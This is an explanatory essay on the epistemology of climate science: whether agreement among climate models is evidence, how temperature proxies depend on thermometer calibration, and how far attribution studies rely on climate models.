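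She then looks at the evidence for each part of the models:

- Laboratory experiments, beginning with John Tyndall's in the nineteenth century, support the core.
- Observations support the other parts to some degree. One group may have measurements of droplet size behind its cloud formula, and another may have measurements of moisture behind a different one. The data are often too incomplete to show which formula is better.
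- With any of these formulas, models with the core produce the observed warming, including its pattern across the globe and at different heights.

Lloyd treats each model much like an experiment that tests the core under different conditions. If the core works with several cloud formulas and several treatments of ocean mixing, its success is unlikely to depend on any one of them. She thinks this increases confidence that greenhouse gases are at least part of the cause of warming.

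Lloyd compares models that share the core with models that lack it, using results from the IPCC's 2007 report. In that report, 14 models with greenhouse gases and other influences produced 58 simulations of the twentieth century, and their average followed the observed warming of about 0.8 °C. Another 19 simulations, from five models with natural influences only, also agreed with one another, but were too cold. Comparing the simulations with observations distinguishes the two sets, which agreement alone could not do, since both had it.

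Her defence is therefore compatible with the objection that comparing models creates no new observations. In her account, the support comes from laboratory work, the measurements behind the formulas and the temperature record. Using several models shows that these observations support the core and not just one lucky combination of settings.

One weakness in her argument is that she treats the models as a random sample from a wide range, but modelling groups build on each other's work and abandon versions that look wrong. Another is that she counts the match with past temperature as a success without much discussion of tuning. She quotes the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl on how reassuring this match seems, but mentions only in a footnote that he went on to criticise that inference. Kiehl himself found that the more sensitive models tended to have weaker forcing.

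Lloyd's argument supports greenhouse gases as a cause of the warming much better than it supports any particular climate sensitivity. Modellers can tune how much a model warms, but they could not easily make simulations with only natural causes match the temperature record. Models that combine the same core with different cloud formulas have sensitivities that differ by several degrees.

Lloyd says "any variety at all" among the models is confirmatory. This is too generous if it includes trivial variety. Two runs of one model at slightly different resolutions differ in a way that nobody suspected of causing the warming, so their agreement removes no serious doubt.

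### Which rival explanation does agreement exclude?

On Schupbach's account of robustness, another agreeing result adds useful rather than trivial variety if it helps rule out a rival explanation of the earlier results. Brownian motion is an example. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen jiggling in water, and one possible explanation was that they were alive. Particles from another plant's pollen would have jiggled too, but that would not have ruled out this explanation. Brown could reject it when he saw the same motion in powdered rock.

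The philosopher Eric Winsberg applies this account to climate science. We can ask whether a second model would have given a different result if some rival explanation of the first model's result had been correct, rather than whether the two models are independent in general. Suppose we suspect that a model warms only because of its cloud formula. To test this, we need a second model with a different cloud formula. The second model can have the same ocean component, programming language and designers as the first, but it cannot test the suspicion if it copies the cloud formula, even if it was built on the other side of the world.

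The family trees are more useful than a single effective number of models because a researcher who suspects an error in a particular component can look up which models have it and check whether the others give the same result. How closely two models are related also depends on the question. Two models with the same ocean component but different atmosphere components are closely related for a study of ocean currents and may be nearly unrelated for a study of clouds.

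The account fits models less neatly than it fits experiments. Brown changed the particles and observed what happened, whereas a modeller who changes a cloud formula calculates what a different set of assumptions implies. This can show that the formula was not responsible for the model's warming, but not that the model's warming resembles the planet's. Another rival explanation is that all the models leave out or misrepresent the same thing, and comparing more models from the same collection cannot rule that out. If the missing process is one that nobody has thought of, researchers also won't know which model would test for it.

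Corey Dethier, another philosopher, denies that this sets models apart. Experiments can share an unknown fault too, as with bacterial mesosomes, which were artefacts of how scientists had prepared the samples. In Dethier's view, whether agreement supports a hypothesis depends on how the reports relate to the truth and to one another, not on whether they come from models or instruments.

Dethier takes a similar view of statistics based on ensembles, which are collections of models or model runs. Critics object that an ensemble is not a random sample of anything, but he replies that statistical inference does not always need one. Scientists do need a justified account of how their data relate to the quantity they want to know, and they may have one for an ensemble in one study but not in another. Ensemble statistics therefore have to be judged study by study, and anyone who uses them has to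 defend that account.

Parker finds that the conditions for relying on agreement among models do not hold for interesting predictions about future climate. Dethier argues that such conditions can be met in principle. They can both be right if the conditions hold for some conclusions but not others.

### A global cause and a regional drought

The first claim is that greenhouse gases warm the planet. Models with different grids, oceans and cloud formulas all show warming when carbon dioxide increases. The variety of cloud formulas makes it implausible that a peculiarity in one of them produces the warming. The models could still all have the same mistake in their radiation physics, and their agreement cannot rule that out. Laboratory measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat can, and Arrhenius also concluded from calculations he did by hand that carbon dioxide warms the planet. Very little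 doubt remains about the physics the models share.

Pirtle and colleagues discuss a 2007 study by Richard Seager and others in which 18 of 19 models projected a drier climate in the American Southwest over the coming century. Seager and his coauthors took this broad consensus as strong evidence. But rainfall there depends on storm tracks and mountains, and a grid with boxes 100 km or more across smooths out the mountains. Models with the same coarse grid could all put the rain in the wrong place, and no laboratory experiment can settle where the storms will go.

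A separate study of the Colorado River basin projected that total precipitation would fall by only about 1%, with a substantial increase in winter. This is consistent with the drying, because warmer air draws more water out of the soil even if rainfall stays the same. That mechanism gives some support to a general forecast of drier land, but much less to a precise one, such as a 10% fall in winter rain by 2050, because the models would also need to simulate storms accurately.

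Let s be the probability that the models share an error that would make them all agree on a conclusion even if it were false. The likelihood ratio of their agreement is then at most 1/s, however many models there are. Suppose, for illustration, that s is 0.01 for the claim about greenhouse gases and 0.3 for the rainfall forecast. The ratio could be as high as 100 for the claim, but no higher than about 3.3 for the forecast. Another ten models with the same coarse grid would therefore add little support for the forecast. A model with a grid fine enough to represent the mountains could add more, because it would test for the error that the others may share.

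## Do temperature proxies inherit their results from thermometers?

Temperature proxies inherit part of their results from thermometers. Most reconstructions of past temperature use thermometer readings to convert proxy measurements into degrees, and researchers often choose proxy records by how well they match those readings. A calibrated reconstruction that rises with the thermometers over the past century is therefore weak evidence of warming. Thermometers have much less influence on which earlier centuries appear warm or cold. Some proxies need no comparison with the recent temperature record, and these also indicate that the world has warmed.

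The dependence matters most for the claim that recent warming is unusual compared with earlier centuries. Thermometer records are enough to establish the warming itself, and the case for a human cause rests mainly on other evidence.

### Calibrating a tree-ring record

Trees near the cold limit of their range usually grow wider rings in warm summers. To turn ring widths into temperatures, researchers start from the years for which they have both. The National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006), a review that a committee of the US Congress requested, describes the usual steps:

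1. Divide the overlap period in two, keeping one part for calibration and the other for checking.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts temperature from ring width in the calibration part.
3. Use the line to predict temperatures in the withheld part from the rings alone, and compare them with the thermometers.
4. If the predictions are good enough, apply the line to rings that grew before there were thermometers.

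*Tree-Ring Based May-July Temperature Reconstruction Since AD 1630* follows this procedure for trees on Mount Shimen in China. These trees grew less in warm years, with a correlation between growth and temperature of −0.69 in the calibration years (1952–1981) and −0.71 in the withheld years (1982–2011). The researchers then swapped the two periods and repeated the check.

One common score for such a check, the reduction of error, compares the squared errors of the predictions with those from guessing the calibration period's average every year. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing. The coefficient of efficiency is stricter because it uses the withheld period's average as the guess. The Mount Shimen record had a reduction of error of 0.46 and a coefficient of efficiency of 0.29 in the first check, and 0.48 and 0.15 in the second. The two scores can differ because, if the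 withheld period is warmer than the calibration period, a proxy can do well on reduction of error just by being higher on average in that period.

The method assumes that ring width varies linearly with temperature and that this relation was the same in the past. The withheld years test both assumptions, but only for recent conditions. The National Research Council warns that the thermometer record is too short to show much about how well a proxy follows slow changes, because 150 years contain very few independent examples of a century-long rise or fall.

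### What the thermometers supply

For a single proxy, the fitted line is:

temperature = a + b × ring width

Thermometers determine a, which sets the zero point, and b, the number of degrees per millimetre of growth. The order of warm and cold centuries comes from the trees. If rings average 1.2 mm in one century and 1.0 mm in another, the first century comes out warmer for any positive b, and doubling b only doubles the difference.

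When a reconstruction combines several proxies, thermometers also influence how much weight each one gets, which can change which periods appear warmer. If one proxy indicates that the twelfth century was warmer than the seventeenth and another indicates the reverse, the result depends on which gets more weight.

Volcanic eruptions provide a check on the order of warm and cold years in the reconstructions. Large eruptions cool the planet for a year or two, and scientists can date them from sulphur in ice cores. Büntgen, Allen and colleagues (2021) compared 15 reconstructions in *The influence of decision-making in tree ring-based climate reconstructions* and found cooling after the 24 strongest eruptions of the past two millennia in all of them. Thermometers could not have produced this result, because most of the eruptions happened long before thermometers existed.

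Proxies and thermometers agree in the calibration years mostly because researchers fitted the proxies to the thermometer readings, just as a tuned climate model matches the data used to tune it. Agreement in the years withheld from calibration is better evidence that the proxy responds to temperature. Neither gives a separate measurement of how much the world has warmed, because researchers use thermometer readings to convert the proxies to degrees. Oreskes lists tree rings and corals beside thermometers as independent signs of warming. Her point holds for the direction of the change, but not for its size if researchers calibrated the proxies against the same warming.

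### Why past anomalies shrink

Calibration by regression also makes past temperatures look less variable than they were. Suppose that a proxy, expressed in degrees, equals temperature plus random noise, and that its correlation with temperature is 0.7. The share of its variance that comes from temperature is then 0.7², or 0.49. The best straight-line prediction multiplies the proxy's departure from the calibration average by this share:

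predicted anomaly = 0.49 × proxy anomaly

If a century was 0.6 °C colder than the calibration period, the noise largely cancels over the hundred years, so the proxy averages about −0.6 °C. The reconstruction shows 0.49 × −0.6, or about −0.3 °C, which is only half the actual difference.

The regression pulls estimates toward the average. This is reasonable for a single year, since an unusually low reading is probably low partly because of noise. But if the readings stay low for a century, noise is an unlikely explanation, and the same correction removes real cooling.

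Researchers can use other methods. Some scale the proxy until it varies as much as the thermometers do. Others use inverse regression, which predicts the proxy from temperature and then turns the equation around. In this example the methods compare as follows, with the error for a single year measured against the error of always guessing the average:

| Method | A century at −0.6 °C appears as | Typical error for one year |
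|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | −0.29 °C | 0.71 |
| Scaling | −0.42 °C | 0.77 |
| Inverse regression | −0.60 °C | 1.02 |

Inverse regression recovers the cold century in full, but its estimates for single years are slightly worse than always guessing the average. The National Research Council favours ordinary regression because its errors are smaller. That is a good reason to use it for individual years similar to those in the calibration period, but shrinkage is a bigger concern when estimating how cold a whole century was.

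Averaging many proxies reduces the problem. If ten proxies like this one had unrelated noise, the regression on their average would recover about −0.54 °C. But according to the National Research Council, fewer than 30 proxy series with annual detail began before the year 1000, so the noise is harder to remove in the centuries where the comparison with today matters most.

Hans von Storch and colleagues tested this in 2004 using a long climate model simulation. They added noise to the simulated temperatures to make pretend proxies, then tried to reconstruct the original temperatures from them. The reconstructions understated the slow swings in temperature, and more noise made the error larger. Two groups that designed their methods to preserve slow changes found swings perhaps twice as large as those in earlier reconstructions. The shrinkage of these swings affects warm periods as well as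 cold ones, so a medieval warm period would also look too mild beside modern thermometer readings.

### Choosing records that match

Suppose a researcher generates 1,000 random series that drift up and down and have nothing to do with temperature. She keeps the 50 that best match the rise in thermometer readings since 1900 and averages them. The average rises after 1900 because she chose series that did. Before 1900 the 50 series drift in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out, so their average is comparatively flat, varying only about a seventh as much as a single series.

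Real proxies contain some temperature signal, so the effect is milder, but choosing them by how well they match the thermometer record still favours proxies whose noise happened to rise with it. Giving proxies unequal weights can do the same. *A Statistical Analysis of Multiple Temperature Proxies* (McShane and Wyner, 2011) points out that proxies are only weakly related to temperature and that there are far more of them than years of thermometer data to fit. A regression without further restrictions can then find weights that reproduce the thermometer record from almost any set of proxies.

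The best-known dispute about this concerns the "hockey stick", a reconstruction of northern hemisphere temperature that Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published in 1998 and extended to a thousand years in 1999. In it, temperature declined gently until the nineteenth century and then rose sharply. To avoid fitting too many proxies at once, Mann, Bradley and Hughes used principal component analysis, which replaces many series with a few weighted combinations that preserve most of the variation. But they measured each series from its average in the calibration period instead of over the whole record. A series whose recent values differed from its earlier ones therefore seemed to vary more and received more weight.

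Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, two critics of the reconstruction, showed that this procedure could produce a spurious trend, and the National Research Council agreed. Even when the inputs are random series with no common trend, the leading combination tends to have a trend, because the procedure favours series whose values in the calibration period happen to differ from their values in the rest of the record. The Council did not recommend the procedure, but found that it had little influence on the hemispheric result, since reconstructions made without it had a similar shape.

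The Council was more concerned about the choice of records. For the period before the sixteenth century, the 1999 reconstruction depended strongly on trees from the Great Basin in the western United States. The Council had high confidence in the pre-industrial cooling of the Little Ice Age and in the twentieth-century warming. The Council found it "plausible" that the last decades of the twentieth century were warmer than any comparable period in the preceding millennium, and had less confidence in Mann and colleagues' claims about single years and decades.

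Researchers still select which records to use. Emile-Geay, McKay and colleagues (2017), in *A global multiproxy database for temperature reconstructions of the Common Era*, assembled 692 records from trees, corals, ice, sediments and other archives. They included tree-ring records only if growth increased with local or regional temperature. This rule excluded 124 ring-width series that had been in their earlier collections, and would exclude a record like the one from Mount Shimen. They chose it because when trees grow less in warm years, the immediate cause is usually a lack of water, so the rings may reflect rainfall instead of temperature.

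Of the 597 records that overlapped enough with thermometer data, 411 correlated significantly with annual temperature somewhere within 2,000 km. Testing many places produces some matches by chance, and correcting for this left 277 records. Only 181 correlated significantly with the nearest point in the temperature data.

Averages of the records had broadly similar patterns under different screening rules, which is evidence against the idea that strict screening created the recent rise. This can't fully exclude a selection effect, because even the least strict version contains only tree records that had already passed the test for growth in warm years. A stricter test would remove the long-term trend from both the proxy and temperature series before comparing them. This would favor proxies that follow year-to-year changes in temperature over those that merely rise over the same century.

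### Trees that stopped following the thermometers

In some northern trees, ring width or wood density followed summer temperatures for decades, but from about 1960 or 1970, depending on the site, it indicated less warming than thermometers did. Scientists call this the divergence problem. Proposed causes include pollution, the methods used to process the rings, and the choice of temperature data for calibration.

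Divergence casts doubt on the assumption that trees have always responded to temperature in the same way. If some trees failed to register the warmth of the 1990s, they might also have failed to register a warm period in the Middle Ages, and that period would look cooler than it was. In 2006, the National Research Council thought the problem was confined to the twentieth century and to places north of 55°N, but said that it reduced confidence in the affected records. A researcher could get a better fit by leaving the diverging decades out of the calibration, but this would exclude the evidence that the trees' response had changed.

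The same mismatch counts against the suspicion that proxies merely repeat the thermometers. If calibration guaranteed agreement, these trees could not have disagreed.

### Fifteen groups and the same trees

Büntgen and colleagues tested how much a temperature reconstruction depends on who makes it. They gave 15 experienced groups the same nine sets of tree-ring widths and asked each for its best reconstruction of northern summer temperatures over the past 2,000 years. The experiment was double-blind to keep the groups' methods independent of one another.

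Nine groups used every site, five groups used seven sites, and one used five sites. Eleven calibrated against June to August temperatures, and the others chose different months. No two groups used exactly the same temperature data. They also removed the effect of a tree's age in different ways. Young trees usually grow wider rings than old ones, so researchers have to subtract an age trend, which may also remove slow changes in climate.

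The average of the 15 reconstructions followed measured temperatures well, with a correlation of between 0.76 and 0.79. Individual results varied much more:

| Summer | Average anomaly | Range across the 15 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 536, after a large eruption | −1.54 °C | −3.36 to −0.38 °C |
| 2012 | 0.84 °C | 0.22 to 1.67 °C |

In nine of the reconstructions, the warmest summer of the whole period fell between 1994 and 2016. The average warming since the mid-twentieth century also stood out from the previous two millennia, even though several groups' results clearly diverged and were about 0.4 °C too cold in the 1990s. Temperature anomalies are relative to the 1961–1990 average.

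Three reconstructions tracked the recent warming especially closely, but this did not make them the best guides to the past. One of them had thermometer readings spliced into it. The groups that produced that reconstruction and one of the other two had removed the age trend from each tree separately, and Büntgen and colleagues think both reconstructions probably understate slow changes. They advise against choosing a method only for its fit in the calibration period. Choosing by the match with thermometers could favor a reconstruction that shows too little past temperature change.

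Thermometers also affected where the groups seemed to agree. When Büntgen and colleagues aligned the curves on 1961–1990, they were closest together during the recent warming and furthest apart in the sixth century. When they aligned the curves on the cold years 536–565 instead, the spread narrowed in the sixth century and widened in the twentieth. Some of the apparent agreement about recent warming therefore comes from using a recent reference period.

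All 15 groups used the same trees, so their agreement doesn't rule out a fault in the trees. Their agreement is better evidence that the unusual recent warming does not come from one group's choices. Büntgen and colleagues also compared the average with a separate reconstruction from wood density, which responds more quickly to temperature than ring width does. The correlation was 0.44 from 600 to 2002 and 0.63 since 1600. The lower figure may be partly due to the density data, which come from only three sites before 1363.

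*Revising Alpine summer temperatures since 881 CE*, a Swiss reconstruction from 2024, shows similar sensitivity on a smaller scale. The choice of data, the treatment of the trees' slow recovery from bad years, and the calibration method all changed the result. The reconstruction has weaker long-term trends than earlier ones for the region, but agrees well with large eruptions. It indicates that the eruption of Samalas in 1257 cooled the Alps more than that of Tambora in 1815.

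The National Research Council noted that some published reconstructions use the same early records and "cannot be considered as completely independent". When Büntgen and colleagues ran their study, still only nine suitable ring-width series covered the past two millennia in the northern hemisphere. Counting each reconstruction as independent therefore exaggerates the evidence, much as counting related climate models does.

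### Proxies without thermometer calibration

The simplest way to avoid taking a temperature scale from thermometers is to leave the proxies unconverted. In *Global warming in an independent record of the past 130 years*, Anderson, Mauk and colleagues (2013) used 173 series from corals, ice cores, cave deposits, sediments and historical documents, but no tree rings. They expressed each series as a departure from its own behaviour in 1901–2000, not in degrees, and averaged the results.

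Their index rose significantly from 1880 to 1995. Like the thermometer record, it had two periods of warming and a warm spell in the 1940s. Nobody had fitted the index to that record, so the agreement is real support. Skeptical Science, a website that defends mainstream climate science, quotes their conclusion that the warming trend "is supported by independent evidence". The headline of Physics Today's *Paleoclimatology validates climatology’s modern thermometric record* (2013) adds "and vice versa". That is fair, because two sources that nobody has adjusted to match can each increase confidence in the other.

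The index is not in degrees, so it supports the direction and timing of the warming but not its size. Thermometers may also have influenced which series it includes, because Anderson and colleagues chose series that scientists already considered sensitive to temperature, and some of those judgements may have relied partly on comparisons with thermometers. *A global database of Holocene paleotemperature records* compares calibrated proxies with 43 that nobody had converted to degrees. The averages of the two groups follow the same general pattern over the past 12,000 years, although many of the 43 come from polar ice and so represent the rest of the world poorly.

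Boreholes do give past temperatures in degrees. When the ground surface warms, heat spreads slowly downwards, and a change that began a century ago has reached a depth of roughly 100 metres. Researchers lower a thermometer into a hole and use the physics of heat conduction to work out what surface history would have produced the temperatures they find. The method uses a thermometer, but its results aren't fitted to the historical air temperature record. Conduction blurs the past, so only slow changes can be recovered. Snow can also insulate the ground, so ground and air temperatures may change by different amounts. The National Research Council found boreholes and records of glacier length consistent with temperature reconstructions for the period since about 1600.

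Some proxies can also be calibrated in the laboratory. Certain plankton build shells that contain more magnesium, relative to calcium, when the water is warmer, and biologists can measure this relation directly by growing them in tanks at known temperatures. Emile-Geay and colleagues contrast this with calibration over time and describe another method, which compares shells or other remains from places that are warm and cold today. That method uses modern temperatures but not the warming trend, so an error in the trend would not carry over into the reconstruction.

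These methods have their own assumptions. Saltier water can also raise the amount of magnesium in a shell, for example, and a relation measured in a tank may not hold in the ocean. Parker points to a small philosophical literature on them, with work by Martin Vezér, by Joseph Wilson and Garrett Boudinot, and by Aja Watkins. Wilson and Boudinot argue that thermometers are as much an indirect method as proxies are, since scientists using a thermometer also infer temperature from something else, such as the expansion of a liquid. They think the difference lies in how scientists deal with other causes that affect the reading. An experimenter can hold salinity constant in a tank, but not for a shell that formed 500 years ago.

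Vezér analyses temperature reconstruction as reasoning from varied evidence. On Schupbach's account of robustness, boreholes and shells add useful variety because their errors have different causes from those in tree rings. Changes in rainfall can distort temperature estimates from tree rings, and changes in salinity can distort estimates from shells, but neither would explain why both indicate the same warming. If researchers had calibrated both to the same thermometer record, however, the calibration could explain part of that agreement.

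### Reconstructions that contain a climate model

Some recent reconstructions use a method called data assimilation to combine proxies with climate model output. Researchers start with a model's estimate of past temperature and calculate the proxy values that would be expected if it were right. They then adjust the estimate based on the difference between the calculated and actual values, giving more weight to whichever source is less uncertain.

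Suppose a model puts the cooling in some past period at 4 °C and proxies put it at 6 °C. If the two are equally uncertain, the blended estimate is 5 °C. If the proxies' typical error is twice the model's, the estimate is 4.4 °C. For places with no proxies nearby, the model also determines how a change at another site affects the estimate.

Jessica Tierney and colleagues used this approach in 2020 to estimate temperatures at the coldest stage of the last ice age, and Matthew Osman and colleagues extended it in 2021 to the past 24,000 years. It produces a complete map that is consistent with the model's physics. But if someone later uses the map to test the same model, part of the agreement comes from the model itself. Researchers can reduce this problem by checking the map against proxies they left out, or by repeating the work with a different model. This dependence matters when scientists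 use past climates to estimate climate sensitivity.

A blended reconstruction can also depend on thermometers. *Arctic amplification modulated by Atlantic Multidecadal Oscillation and greenhouse forcing* combines a prior estimate of temperature with 396 proxies, 370 of them from trees. The study calculated each proxy's expected value using a straight-line relation fitted to thermometer data. Its proxies come from Emile-Geay and colleagues' database, so the screening of tree records affects this study too.

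### Dates aligned to Earth's orbit

Researchers studying much older climates may borrow their dates from astronomy. Ocean sediments too old for radiocarbon dating are hard to date directly. Slow cycles in Earth's orbit, of about 20,000 to 100,000 years, change how much sunlight different regions receive, and astronomers can calculate when each cycle peaked. Researchers sometimes stretch or compress a sediment record's timescale until its warm and cold periods line up with these peaks. They call this orbital tuning, although it adjusts dates, not a climate model.

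Aligning sediment records to orbital cycles improves their dates if the orbital theory of the ice ages is right. But the match in timing isn't evidence for the theory, because the alignment created it. Two records aligned to the same cycle will appear to have changed at the same time, even if one lagged behind the other. Too much adjustment can create features that are not in the data, as happened in SPECMAP, an early standard record of the ice ages. Dates from radioactive decay provide a separate check where suitable material exists.

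None of this affects the dates of tree rings, which researchers count year by year. Büntgen and colleagues checked the count separately, using sudden jumps in atmospheric radiocarbon in 774 and 993 that left traces in the wood that grew in those years. The traces appeared in the expected rings in all nine of their datasets.

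## How much do attribution studies depend on climate models?

Attribution studies depend on climate models for most of their numbers. To estimate how many degrees of warming greenhouse gases caused, researchers usually rely on models for both the expected pattern of that warming and how much the climate fluctuates on its own. The broader conclusion that people caused most of the warming depends less on models, because measurements of the ocean and the upper atmosphere are strong evidence against the main alternative explanations.

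### The fingerprint equation

The usual method is a regression. For causes 1 to n:

observed change = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ + ε

Each X is a fingerprint, the change that models simulate when only one cause varies. Each β is a weight, and ε is internal variability, fluctuations such as El Niño that occur without any forcing. Researchers look for the weights that make the combined fingerprints best match the observations. If a weight is clearly above zero, they have detected that cause. If its uncertainty range also includes 1, the simulated response is about the right size.

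Gillett, Kirchmeier-Young and colleagues (2021), in *Constraining human contributions to observed warming since the pre-industrial period*, applied this method to the global temperature record from 1850 to 2019, which they reduced to 34 five-year averages. Models entered the analysis in four places:

- **Fingerprints.** They averaged the simulated responses of 13 CMIP6 models, giving each model equal weight.
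- **Internal variability.** Runs of one model with the same forcings differ only because of internal variability. From these differences, they obtained 478 samples of it.
- **The check on the fit.** They used half of the samples to estimate the weights. They used the other half to test whether the part of the record that the fingerprints left unexplained was small enough to be internal variability.
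- **Global coverage.** The thermometer record has gaps and mixes air temperatures with sea temperatures. In the simulations, air temperature over the whole globe rose 17% more than this incomplete mixture, so they raised the observed warming from 0.94 to 1.10 °C.

The models also need a history of each forcing. If the history of aerosol emissions is wrong, the aerosol fingerprint will be wrong too, however good the model is.

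### What the weights correct

Suppose a model simulates 1.0 °C of greenhouse warming and the regression gives its fingerprint a weight of 1.4. The estimate of actual greenhouse warming is then 1.4 °C. If the developers had made the model twice as sensitive without changing the timing of the warming, it would have simulated 2.0 °C, the weight would have been 0.7, and the estimate would still have been 1.4 °C. Tuning that changes only the size of the simulated warming therefore doesn't affect the estimate.

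Gillett and colleagues found that such corrections were often needed. One of the 13 models responded too strongly to human influences as a whole, and three responded too weakly. For the average of all 13, the greenhouse weight was close to 1, but the aerosol weight was 0.76, so the simulated aerosol cooling was about 30% too strong.

The weights only partly correct for tuning. Researchers treat a weight near 1 as a sign that the model is realistic, and a model tuned to past warming is more likely to have one. Tuning can also change the timing of the simulated warming, for example by strengthening aerosol cooling in the middle of the century.

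In 2021 the IPCC concluded with high confidence that tuning had not substantially influenced its attribution results. Only two of the 13 models had documented tuning towards past warming. Among CMIP6 models in general, average temperatures did not differ significantly between tuned and untuned models. The IPCC also argued that modellers tune to global averages, which does little to change the pattern of warming in space and time.

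This last argument is weaker for Gillett and colleagues' study, because their main analysis used only global averages and so had no spatial pattern to rely on. They chose global averages because earlier work suggested that spatial detail might not make the results more robust. When they used a separate average for each hemisphere, the estimate of total human-caused warming hardly changed, but the range for greenhouse gases moved from 1.16–1.95 °C to 1.36–2.04 °C. The count of two tuned models also leaves out less direct influences of past warming, such as a decision to omit a process because the simulated warming already looks reasonable.

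### What the weights cannot correct

A weight can make a fingerprint larger or smaller but cannot change its shape. The Australian model ACCESS-ESM1-5 simulated almost no warming before 1980, so no weight could make it match the observed history. It was the only one of the 13 models with which Gillett and colleagues failed to detect human influence. With six models, including this one, the unexplained part of the record was too large to be internal variability. Gillett and colleagues suspected that these models were too cold in the middle of the twentieth century. With the average of all 13, the unexplained part was small enough to be internal variability, perhaps because some of the models' errors cancelled out.

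Models also get some vertical patterns of warming wrong. The IPCC has medium confidence that models overestimated warming in the upper tropical troposphere (the troposphere is the lowest layer of the atmosphere) by at least 0.1 °C per decade between 1979 and 2014. This error would affect a fingerprint study that used temperatures at different heights.

It is also difficult to separate greenhouse warming from aerosol cooling. Suppose a model simulates 1.5 °C of greenhouse warming and 0.5 °C of aerosol cooling, and the observed warming is 1.0 °C. Weights of 1 and 1 reproduce the observation, but so do weights of 1.2 and 1.6, which imply 1.8 °C of warming and 0.8 °C of cooling. If the two effects had always grown in proportion, nobody could tell which pair was right. But aerosol cooling levelled off while greenhouse warming kept increasing, so researchers can use the record to separate them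 to some extent.

Gillett and colleagues could separate greenhouse warming from aerosol cooling only to a limited extent. They detected the combined human influence with 12 of the 13 models and greenhouse gases with 11, but aerosols with only six. Their range for total human-caused warming was 0.92–1.30 °C, and their range for greenhouse warming was about twice as wide. An overestimate of greenhouse warming tends to come with an overestimate of aerosol cooling, so the errors largely cancel in the total.

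If the models understate internal variability, the uncertainty ranges will be too narrow. Suppose a weight is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.3. Its 90% range is 0.31 to 1.29, which excludes zero, so researchers would report a detection. If the real variability is twice as large as the models suggest, the standard error is 0.6 and the range is −0.19 to 1.79, which includes zero, so there is no detection.

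The regression also divides the warming only among the causes that researchers include. Parker discusses the proposal that cosmic rays have caused recent warming by affecting clouds. Climate models usually leave out this effect, so fingerprint studies do not directly test it. The evidence against it comes from laboratory experiments and observations, and the IPCC considers the contribution of cosmic rays since 1750 negligible.

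Gillett and colleagues tested the whole procedure by treating each model in turn as the real world and trying to recover its known responses using the other 12. Their 90% ranges contained the right answer 91% of the time for greenhouse gases, 90% for aerosols and 79% for natural causes. The first two results are good, but this test, like the similar test of weighted model averages, cannot reveal an error common to all the models.

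### The studies behind the IPCC's 2021 estimate

The IPCC based its 2021 estimate on three studies, including Gillett and colleagues' paper. In the second, from 2021, Aurélien Ribes and others started from the range of CMIP6 simulations and narrowed it using the observed warming. In the third, from 2017, Karsten Haustein and others fitted the temperature record to the output of a much simpler model, which converts forcings into a global temperature without simulating weather.

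The IPCC compared these results with a separate warming estimate from another chapter of its report. That estimate came from a model with just two layers, based on the chapter's own assessments of forcing and climate sensitivity.

| Estimate | Where the expected response comes from | How the temperature record enters | Human-caused warming by 2010–2019 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillett and colleagues | 13 CMIP6 models | Determines the weights | 1.11 (0.92 to 1.30) |
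| Ribes and others | CMIP6 models | Narrows the simulated range | 1.03 (0.89 to 1.17) |
| Haustein and others | Simple model with estimated forcings | Determines the weights | 1.06 (0.94 to 1.22) |
| Forcing-based | Two-layer model with assessed forcings and sensitivity | Indirectly, as part of the evidence on sensitivity | Close to the others |

The two CMIP6 studies overlap the most. Their models follow a common experimental design and use the same forcing histories, so an error in those histories would affect both. Ribes also developed the algorithm that Gillett and colleagues used, and Ribes and Gillett co-authored each other's papers.

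All three attribution studies also start from nearly the same observed warming, about 1.1 °C, and divide it among human causes, natural forcings and internal variability. Once a study finds that the natural contributions are small, its estimate of the human contribution must be close to 1.1 °C. The agreement in the table is therefore mainly evidence that natural causes contributed little, and weaker evidence that each method measures the human contribution accurately.

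The studies' estimates differed more for the recent rate of warming. Gillett and colleagues estimated that humans caused warming of 0.35 °C per decade in 2010–2019 (range 0.30 to 0.41), while Ribes and others estimated 0.23 °C (range 0.18 to 0.29). The studies used the same generation of models, but their ranges do not overlap, so at least one range must miss the true rate. The IPCC kept its earlier likely range of 0.1 to 0.3 °C per decade, which excludes Gillett and colleagues' best estimate.

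The IPCC wrote that the agreement between the attribution studies and the forcing-based estimate "enhances confidence" in the size and causes of the warming. This is reasonable, because a calculation from forcing and sensitivity could easily have given a result far from the observed warming. But the agreement adds less confidence than it would if the estimate were fully separate, because scientists had used past warming as part of the evidence for the sensitivity figure.

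The IPCC's combined range for greenhouse gases, 1.0 to 2.0 °C, covers only the two CMIP6 studies, because Haustein and others gave no range for greenhouse gases alone. When Gillett and colleagues grouped the causes as the IPCC did, with ozone alongside aerosols, their range was 1.06 to 1.94 °C. Rounding that outwards to the nearest 0.1 °C gives 1.0 to 2.0, so if the IPCC used this version, the second study did not widen the range.

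The IPCC gave several reasons for calling its combined ranges only "likely": models probably omit some sources of internal variability, some models may be too simple, and studies may understate model uncertainty when they use small sets of interdependent models. The downgrade therefore makes some allowance for interdependence among models, but the IPCC did not calculate how large that allowance should be.

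Later estimates share much of this structure. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024*, an update that Piers Forster and others published in 2025, applied the same three attribution methods to newer data and put human-caused warming in 2024 at 1.36 °C, with a range of 1.1 to 1.7 °C. The new data make the estimate more current, but reusing the same methods cannot reveal a fault in those methods.

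### Could internal variability explain more of the warming?

The philosopher Joel Katzav argued in 2013 that attribution studies had not ruled out the possibility that greenhouse gases caused somewhat less than half of the warming since 1950, with internal variability and other factors contributing more than scientists usually suppose. According to Parker, Katzav objected that the studies relied on best guesses of internal variability from simulations instead of investigating how large it could plausibly be. In Mayo's terms, the studies had not severely tested the claim that people caused most of the warming. Katzav accepted that there might be good evidence for the weaker claim that people caused some of it.

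Later studies have allowed for more uncertainty about variability, but the evidence on whether models get it right is mixed. According to the IPCC, one comparison with proxies found that models understate the variance of ocean temperature over centuries by a factor of at least ten, while others found good agreement over the past millennium. Some CMIP6 models instead fluctuate more than proxies suggest. In the five most variable models, the unforced swings approach half the size of the observed warming.

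Those five models partly support Katzav's objection. But internal variability could explain half the warming only if the real climate fluctuated even more than these models do, and if a large upward swing coincided with the rise in greenhouse gases. The swing would also have to match the geographical pattern of the observed warming, but even in the most variable models, unforced swings have a different pattern from forced warming.

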